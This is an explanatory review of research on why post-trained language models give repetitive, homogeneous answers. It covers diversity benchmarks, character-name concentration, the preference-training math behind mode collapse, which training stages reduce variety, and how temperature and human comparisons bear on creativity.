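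Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compares time to. Of the answers from the 43 original models, 90% compared time to a river, 3% compared it to weaving, and slightly more than that compared it to a thief. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were more concentrated than it implied. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so these results are a poor guide to metaphors in general.

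The reanalysis included 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These models used a river in 81% of their metaphors for time. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.9. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 across all 12 topics, so the newer models were still about as repetitive as the earlier ones on this measure.

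Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench does include a small human comparison. Its 1,100 prompts consist of 100 that the researchers wrote and 1,000 from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answers ten times at temperature 1, and the benchmark counts the groups of equivalent answers. It also calculates a utility score:

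utility = (1 - p) / (1 - p^k) × Σ p^(i-1) × n_i × u_i

Here k is the number of answers, u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and n_i is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The assumed chance that a user asks for another answer is p, set at 0.8. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score only 2.24.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
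|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most varied answers, but many of them were poor, and its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models tested.

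Eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight work or study at the same institution. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. The paper prints five GPT-4o answers to the same question, and all five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid.

That comparison is between one model and a group of people. Zhang and colleagues note that a single person would probably name the same car every time. A user who wants reliable advice may prefer a model that is just as consistent, but a user who asks for a dice roll needs the answers to vary.

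The scores on the NoveltyBench leaderboard are old, all dating from March 2025. The leaderboard lists each model's number of distinct answers as exactly one higher than the paper does, which doesn't change the ranking. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a rerun in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, gave GPT-4o mini 2.62 distinct answers in December 2025, close to the paper's 2.65. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists scores from several creativity benchmarks but has no NoveltyBench scores for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

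### Chatbot answers and web search

Wright and colleagues studied the range of facts that people learn from chatbots, using 27 models and 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as a request for an essay. The models answered each request twice, once from their training alone and once with extracts from web pages. The 1.7 million answers contained about 70 million claims.

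Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate the variety of a varied source, because its rarer claims take longer to appear. The researchers therefore estimated coverage, the share of a source's output made up of claims already seen. If 200 out of 1,000 claims appear only once, about 20% of further claims would be new, so coverage is about 80%. For each topic, they trimmed every model's sample to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

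For comparison, they extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results had an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.7% as GPT-5's shortfall.

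The real gap is probably larger, because the search sample usually had lower coverage than the models' samples. However, few people read 40 web pages on a topic. The comparison covers what many users could collectively come across, and one person who asks one question may learn more from a chatbot than from the first search result.

Giving models web extracts raised the effective number by about 657, from about 940. The increase was larger for US topics than for those from most other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States.

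The press release came out in September 2026, but the newest model in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025.

### Larger models vary less

Wright and colleagues also found that larger models produced a narrower range of claims. The effective number of claims was about 910 for medium-sized models, about 219 higher for small models and about 186 lower for large ones. They suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same material.

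NoveltyBench shows the same pattern within most model families, though GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which measured the variety of keywords in answers about climate change, also found less variety in larger post-trained models than in smaller ones. Leading models regained some of this variety but were no more varied than the small models. Because these studies use different measures, their agreement is fairly good evidence that larger post-trained models tend to give less varied answers.

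### Are newer models more alike?

The evidence on whether models' answers have become more varied over time is mixed. In Wright and colleagues' data, newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number of claims was more than five times GPT-4o's.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that models from different companies have come to give more similar answers. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models from different companies that came out at about the same time. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat queries and took a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Over this period, the average embedding distance between paired models, which is one minus their similarity, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the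 creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat queries.

Both trends can be real because Wright and colleagues measured how much one model's answers vary, while Patel and colleagues measured how much models differ from each other. Each model could give a wider range of answers while the ranges of different models increasingly overlap.

The results also depend on how diversity is measured. When Wright and colleagues applied the Hivemind paper's embedding measure to their own data, most of the improvement over time disappeared, along with the effects of model size and web extracts. Embeddings may have been too coarse to capture the extra claims. Patel and colleagues used only embeddings and took one answer per model to each prompt. Since the prompts stayed the same, a shared topic can't explain their trend, but answers growing more similar in length or format could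 explain part of it.

### Comparisons with human writing

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum with stories that ten models wrote from the forum's prompts. Human judges and three automatic methods all rated the models' stories as more similar to one another than the human stories were.

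*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching material, such as essay feedback and maths problems, written by people and by models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even when prompted for diversity, these two models produced output that was 66% more homogeneous than the human material by word overlap and 27% more by embedding similarity. At least in teaching, then, models newer than those in the Hivemind and NoveltyBench papers still write less varied material than people do.

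### Character names in fiction

Character names avoid many of the measurement problems above, because two characters either share a name or don't. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) used 20 model versions to generate 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, such as Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

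Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

collision probability = Σ c_i (c_i - 1) / (N (N - 1))

Here c_i is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. With no special instructions, the average was 7.3%, about what picking names at random from a list of 14 would give. Models ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

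Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. The names' popularity among real people doesn't explain this. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register. However, the study has no human-written stories for comparison, and novelists don't choose names in the same proportions as parents.

Telling models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and neither did letting them reason before writing. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names cut the collision probability to about 1.6%, but the models began overusing other names. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The names also became stranger, and the share of English names found in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. A method that tracked names across stories and rejected overused ones worked better. Its collision probability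 was 0.4%, and 44% of its English names were in the register. The researchers found no evidence that this method made the plots more varied.

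## Why do trained models favour typical answers?

Much of this repetition arises in post-training, which usually has two or three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Any of these stages can reduce variety, but the mathematical explanation is clearest for preference training.

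### What preference training aims for

Preference training uses the raters' choices to estimate a reward r(y) for each possible answer y. The usual aim is then to maximise

E[r(y)] - b × KL(p, p_ref)

Here p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) over p's answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they move apart, and b sets how strongly training penalises that difference. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer.

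With the penalty, the optimum is

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side G(y). The objective then equals b ln Z - b × KL(p, G). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is highest when p and G are the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, has the same optimum but needs no separate reward model.

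### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text to equally good unfamiliar text. They point to psychological research showing that people like things they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the bias as a bonus that depends on how probable the reference model finds the answer:

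r(y) = r_true(y) + a ln p_ref(y)

The first term is the answer's real quality, and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(r_true(y)/b)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + a/b. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + a/b), except that it acts on whole answers and not on one token at a time.

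For example, suppose the reference model produces two equally good jokes, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If a/b is 5, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6^6 is about 0.047 and 0.4^6 is about 0.004, the trained model produces the first joke 92% of the time and the second 8%. The effective number of jokes falls from 1.96 to 1.32. The second joke would need a true reward 2.4b higher than the first to become equally likely, compared with 0.4b without the typicality bonus.

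The formula simplifies real training by using one model as both the reference and the measure of typicality. Developers usually fine-tune the base model before preference training, so the reference model differs from the base model. If what raters find familiar follows the base model, equally good answers end up with probabilities proportional to p_ref(y) × p_base(y)^(a/b). Training still favours typical text, but the effect is no longer exactly the same as lowering the temperature.

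### Collapse without typicality bias

Mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few answers when many others would be as good, can also happen if raters have no such bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare two answers:

p(y_1) / p(y_2) = p_ref(y_1) / p_ref(y_2) × exp((r(y_1) - r(y_2)) / b)

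If the two jokes earn exactly equal rewards, training keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model, however weak the penalty. They would stay at 60% and 40%.

Small differences in reward have large effects when the penalty is weak. With b at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 10^43. Estimated rewards are rarely exactly equal, so a model trained to the optimum would nearly always give whichever answer happened to score highest. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

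This second mechanism explains why a model repeats itself, but not why the answer it repeats is usually a typical one. If the less common joke scored 0.01 higher by accident, a model trained with b at 0.001 would tell it more than 99.99% of the time. Typicality bias favours typical answers because it systematically raises the scores of familiar ones.

Models sometimes settle on unusual answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. Valparaíso is surely not the city that appears most often in ordinary text, although a request for a random city may itself call for a less obvious one. The character name Elara is also hard to explain by typicality alone. Accidental differences in reward, or a narrow set of training examples, could explain such favourites better.

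### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score. They then tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness score.

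The estimate of a was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being preferred. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

These figures can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + a/b, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a bonus of 0.57 per unit of the average equals 0.0057 per unit of the total. The exponent is then 1.06 if b is 0.1 and 6.7 if b is 0.001. The same bias among raters could therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the penalty. The value a/b = 5 in the example above is plausible only when the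 penalty is weak.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A base model may give higher probability to clear, well-organised text, and raters may prefer that text for its clarity rather than its familiarity. Controlling for correctness is even less useful for jokes and stories, where typicality bias should matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, using five base models to measure typicality. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores to control for quality. The labels in one dataset also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

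West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people to compare four-line poems by a Llama 3.1 base model and two assistants built from it. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four topics, but never the one rated most pleasant. Raters' overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and -0.08 with originality. These correlations are rough because each model wrote only five poems per topic, but they suggest that training on such preferences would do little to reward originality.

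### Which stage removes the variety?

If typicality bias in preference data were the main cause, most of the loss of diversity should occur during preference training. Two studies of Tulu 3 70B can be used to check this. Tulu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, and its developers released a copy after each training stage. Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of its poems. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the probability of each move and so could exploit any predictable pattern. The game scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

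| Stage | Poem diversity | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | -15.0 | 51.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | -21.3 | 6.2 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 10.8% | -34.0 | -30.2 |

A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and about 71 in hide-and-seek, so even the base model was somewhat predictable. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both made it more predictable. Supervised fine-tuning caused about 70% of the total loss in poem diversity and slightly more than half of the loss in hide-and-seek, while preference training caused more of the loss in rock-paper-scissors. Typicality bias in the preference data can't explain the loss from supervised fine-tuning, which happened before preference training.

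Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide the most detailed study of the stages. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released the training data. The tests covered 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values, with 16 answers to each prompt. Three lines of models start from the same base:

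- Think learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its fine-tuning data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct answers directly. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

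The next table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | -7 | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and little more during preference training. Instruct started from that less diverse model. Training on broader data restored a good part of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed most of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when diversity is lost, while the final level is much the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two lines also differ in format and in their preference pairs.

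RL-Zero kept its variety partly because training changed it less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%. A later section covers how reinforcement learning on checkable problems affects exploration.

The Olmo results don't rule out an indirect effect of typicality bias. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had themselves been post-trained, so their answers may already have reflected what raters like. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this.

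A few thousand examples may be enough to create a cliché. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The training stage that reduces diversity also differs between models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which diversity survived supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO, the opposite of the pattern in Think.

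### How much of the loss matters?

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On one set of coding problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, which means nearly all of it had come from removing errors. The remaining share was 38% on another coding set, 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

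The trade-off is harder to judge in story writing, where there are no correct answers. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini is also a post-trained model, so it may favour the kind of stories they produce.

The narrowing is hard to see in the wording of answers. In the Think line, the model learned to say similar things in more varied language. A measure of varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

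Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning was causing the Think models to converge on the same answers. They made the models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the checkable tasks they report, but diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task. Stories became slightly more varied. The narrowing therefore comes mostly from what the models learned, not from reasoning before they answer.

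### Is it only a lower temperature?

Asking for a random number is a simple test of the sharpening formula, because every answer is equally good and very short. West and Potts asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model's most common answer was 7, but its choices were fairly even. The post-trained versions favoured 7 much more, and Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. This matches the formula's prediction that training exaggerates a preference the base model already had.

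However, the bias persisted when West and Potts used temperature to account for differences in entropy, so post-training had changed more than the sharpness of the distribution. Ten-number sequences from the base model most often contained three repeats, as truly random ones do, while those from every post-trained version most often contained none. Avoiding repeats makes a list look more random to people but makes the next number easier to guess.

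The evidence on sampling rules supports the same conclusion. If post-training had only raised the probability of each whole answer to a power, the right increase in temperature would restore the original distribution, at least for whole answers. But tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed that a higher temperature introduces errors along with the missing answers.

The prompt format may also contribute. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that software places around the user's message and the model's reply. These markers appear throughout post-training, so they could trigger the narrower behaviour by themselves. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found such an effect. West and Potts used each model's own prompt format, so the template could account for some of the gap they found between base and post-trained models.

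*Verbalized Sampling* shows that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities recovers part of the base model's variety. Post-training therefore leaves many alternative answers in the model but makes them unlikely in reply to an ordinary request.

### Models that vary too much

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that post-trained models can also be too varied. They compared four small assistants with people by measuring collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. The ratio of a model's collision probability to the human one is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people do, and below 1 when it repeats itself less.

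On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers measured the similarity of program structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The programs from both Gemma models were too uniform, and those from both Qwen models were too varied. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may have come from errors.

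Skobelev and colleagues explain why fine-tuning on limited data can push diversity either way. Let p_i be the correct probability of answer i, and let e_i be the model's average error in that probability over many training runs. The average difference between the model's collision probability and the correct one is

variance + Σ e_i² + 2 Σ p_i e_i

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to another. The first two terms are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. Suppose the correct probabilities are 50% and 50%, but training produces 60% and 40% in half of the runs and the reverse in the other half. The probabilities are right on average, but the collision probability is 0.52 in every run instead of 0.50.

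The last term can be negative and outweigh the others. If the correct probabilities are 90% and 10% and the model always gives 80% and 20%, the collision probability is 0.68 when it should be 0.82, so the model's answers are too varied. This can happen when the starting model spreads its answers more widely than the people it should imitate.

More fine-tuning data from the target population brought all four models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it. This result applies to training that imitates a population. Preference training has a different optimum, and if raters favour familiar text, collecting more of their ratings will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

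### Are hallucination and homogeneity the same problem?

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a wide range of failures are forms of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. For example, a model may confidently state a falsehood, or it may always give the same metaphor because it puts too much probability on one of many valid answers. Their framework also covers failures to follow stated odds and misjudgements of the model's own competence, such as using thousands of tokens to add 2 and 3.

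For each failure, Hu and colleagues compare the distribution the model produces with the one it should match. This works well for random numbers, where the target is known, and for surveys, where researchers can measure it. The comparison also covers both errors that Skobelev and colleagues found, too little variety and too much.

The target is much less clear for a story or a metaphor. Suppose most people asked for a metaphor about time would choose a river. A model that matched them exactly would be well calibrated by Skobelev and colleagues' standard but would score poorly on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' measure, which treats all valid answers as equally desirable. "Miscalibrated" has no definite meaning here until someone decides which target is right.

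The two failures are linked when a question has one correct answer, because concentrating on one answer then amounts to being confident in it. Suppose a model gives an answer 60% of the time, and such answers are correct 60% of the time. If raters can't tell which of two answers is correct and prefer the more familiar one, the sharpening formula applies, and with a/b at 5 the model will give that answer 92% of the time. Such answers will still be correct only 60% of the time, but the model will look much more certain of them.

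The Olmo results show that narrowing the range of answers can help or hurt accuracy. On school mathematics problems, Think's answers were nearly identical and 93% of them were correct, compared with 56% for the base model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when using the most frequent of 16 answers than when using a single answer, because each model's answers tended to repeat the misconception.

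The two failures also have partly different causes. Hu and colleagues attribute much of hallucination to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty and so reward guessing. That has little to do with why a model so often names its characters Elias. Hu and colleagues describe their framework as diagnostic, not causal, and the evidence supports that limit. Miscalibration describes how far a model's answers are from a chosen target. To explain why the model favours particular answers, we still have to look at its demonstrations, its raters and the strength of its training penalty.

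## Does more variety make the output more creative?

Researchers usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and useful. Variety can help with novelty, but it doesn't make the output useful. For example, a page of random letters is almost certainly new but worthless as a poem.

Usefulness means different things for different tasks. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had readers rate short stories for novelty and usefulness. The novelty score averages ratings of how novel, original and rare a story is. The usefulness score averages ratings of how well the story suits its audience, whether it could be expanded into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to develop it.

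Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the two dimensions into one score for text that a model writes. Originality, o, is the share of short word sequences in the text that never appear in the model's training data. Quality, q, is a rating from 0 to 1 by GPT-4o. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2oq / (o + q)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. Near-random text with an originality of 0.95 and a quality of 0.05 scores about 0.1, while text with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. An ordinary average would be 0.5 for both texts. However, an old idea in new words still counts as original.

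### One answer, one model, many users

A single answer can be surprising even if the model gives it to everyone. Suppose a model offers every novelist the same brilliant plot. Each book would seem original to someone who had read none of the others, but the books would be near-copies of one another. Repetitive models can also lead to varied books, if novelists use many different models and each model tends to offer one plot that the others don't.

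An informal experiment from early 2026 shows how much these levels can differ. For *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random first names more than 37,000 times, using several prompts. With the simplest prompt for a male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" all 100 times. Other models gave other names most often. The effective number of names was about 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 79 for each of the two most varied models, but 137 for all five together.

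MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* treats diversity as the best measure of creativity for a group of ideas, and novelty and usefulness together as the measure for a single idea. Anyone claiming that AI makes people "more creative" or "less creative" therefore needs to specify whether they mean single ideas or groups of ideas.

### What does a higher temperature do?

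People often describe temperature as a language model's creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales, comparing each with the story that greedy decoding produces.

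Each extra unit of temperature raised novelty by 0.31 points and lowered coherence, meaning how easy the stories were to follow, by 0.24 points. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.12. Going from 0 to 2 would raise novelty by about 0.6 points and lower coherence by about 0.5. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the texts were as stories or on how well their sentences fitted together.

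Peeperkorn and colleagues measured novelty as difference from the model's own default story, which is easier to achieve than difference from stories in general. Their software sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens (top-k with k = 50), so the study may understate how high temperatures affect novelty and coherence. They also compared the embeddings of 100 stories at each temperature and found a large overlap. Higher temperatures made unusual stories more likely, but lower temperatures could already produce most of the same range.

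Later studies also found that the effect is limited, though its size depends on the model and the measure. Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature of a base model, OLMo 7B, from 0.5 to 2. Its combined score for originality and quality rose at first because the wording became more original, then fell as quality dropped. The best temperature differed between stories, lines of poetry and practical puzzles.

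Thennal D K and Hatzel tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and four top-p settings on several versions of OLMo. Only the version with supervised fine-tuning and no later training changed appreciably, with its self-similarity score falling from 99.2 to 76.9. This fits the evidence that later training concentrates probability so heavily that changing the temperature has little effect.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in GPT-4. Raising the model's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the creativity scores of its film synopses and very short stories, but not of its haikus. The scores measure how much the words in a text differ in meaning. In human writing, they correlate strongly with readers' ratings of creativity, but a text that wanders from topic to topic could also score well.

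### How do models compare with people?

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also used the Divergent Association Task, a short test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. The score is

100 × (1 - average cosine similarity)

where the average covers all 45 pairs of words. "Shoes" and "soccer" are close in meaning and lower the score, while "rosemary" and "prickle" raise it.

The researchers compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models scored above the average person, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model. At temperature 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

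GPT-4's lists scored well individually but were very similar to each other. In the main comparison, 70% of them contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Repetition didn't explain GPT-4's high scores, since at higher temperatures it repeated words less across lists and scored better.

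Whether a model beats "the average person" also depends on which people take the test. The average score was 77 among the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment and 81 among the 26,585 people whose results *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison. A model scoring 79 would be above average only in the first study.

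Zhuo and colleagues gave the test to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points on average, but the gains shrank as models grew. The pattern was the same for film plot summaries and didn't change with temperature. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports that the models' rankings on the word test also stayed much the same at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

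The word test covers only half of the definition of creativity, because a list of unrelated nouns doesn't have to be useful for anything. Models have less of an advantage in experiments on idea generation. In *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, Biskjaer and de Rooij pooled 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025 and found a small difference in favour of AI that was not statistically significant. The apparent advantage of AI ideas in originality depended on a few studies.

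Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared 22 chatbots with 102 people, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better on most tasks, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers tried to make the answers more varied by making the sampling more random, the chatbots produced nonsense.

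### Counting only acceptable outputs

If variety without quality has little value, a measure of diversity should leave out failed outputs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built such a measure for computer programs, where software can check both quality and diversity. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any test input.

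The simplest version of the measure is

effective diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs written

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs. Eight work, and all of them are distinct, so its score is 8/32, or 0.25. A post-trained model also writes 32 programs. In its case 28 work, but only 14 of those are distinct, so its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The base model's working programs are more varied, but the post-trained model gives the user a larger number of distinct programs that work.

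The actual results followed this pattern. The table compares preference-trained models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the preference-trained models were more diverse.

| Measure for programs | Difference |
|---|---|
| Embedding diversity, all programs | -1.86 |
| Different behaviour, valid programs only | -1.31 |
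| Effective diversity | +0.77 |

Preference training made the good outputs more alike, but the models produced so many more of them that effective diversity rose. Larger models also had somewhat higher effective diversity than smaller ones, although other studies found that larger models repeat themselves more.

The standard for validity was low, since a program only had to run and return something. For their main comparisons, Shypula and colleagues used a version of the measure that compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would therefore score 0.52, while a model that wrote 32 copies of the working program would score 0.

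They also tested stories, with GPT-4.1 mini rating quality and similarity from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of stories is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 - similarity)

Preference-trained models again wrote more similar stories but scored higher overall. This formula gives quality a lot of weight. Two stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.07, while two with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32. Someone who cares more about variety could reasonably choose a formula that ranks the models differently.

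Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training can make single outputs more original. In lines of poetry, the share of five-word sequences absent from the training data was 41% for the OLMo 7B base model and 71% for its post-trained version. Quality also rose, from 0.39 to 0.62. This was the only pair of base and post-trained models they tested. The result doesn't contradict the finding that post-trained models repeat themselves, because a model can write a line that appears nowhere in its training data and then write nearly the same line for the next user.

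### What happens to people's work?

Doshi and Hauser tested both levels in one experiment. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI. The table shows the change relative to people who worked alone.

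| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories (0 to 100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The stories could become both more novel and more alike because readers rated them individually. Each reader saw only six stories, and an idea can be new to that reader even if dozens of other writers have used it. The increase in similarity was small in absolute terms, but the scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, and the increase was about a tenth of that range.

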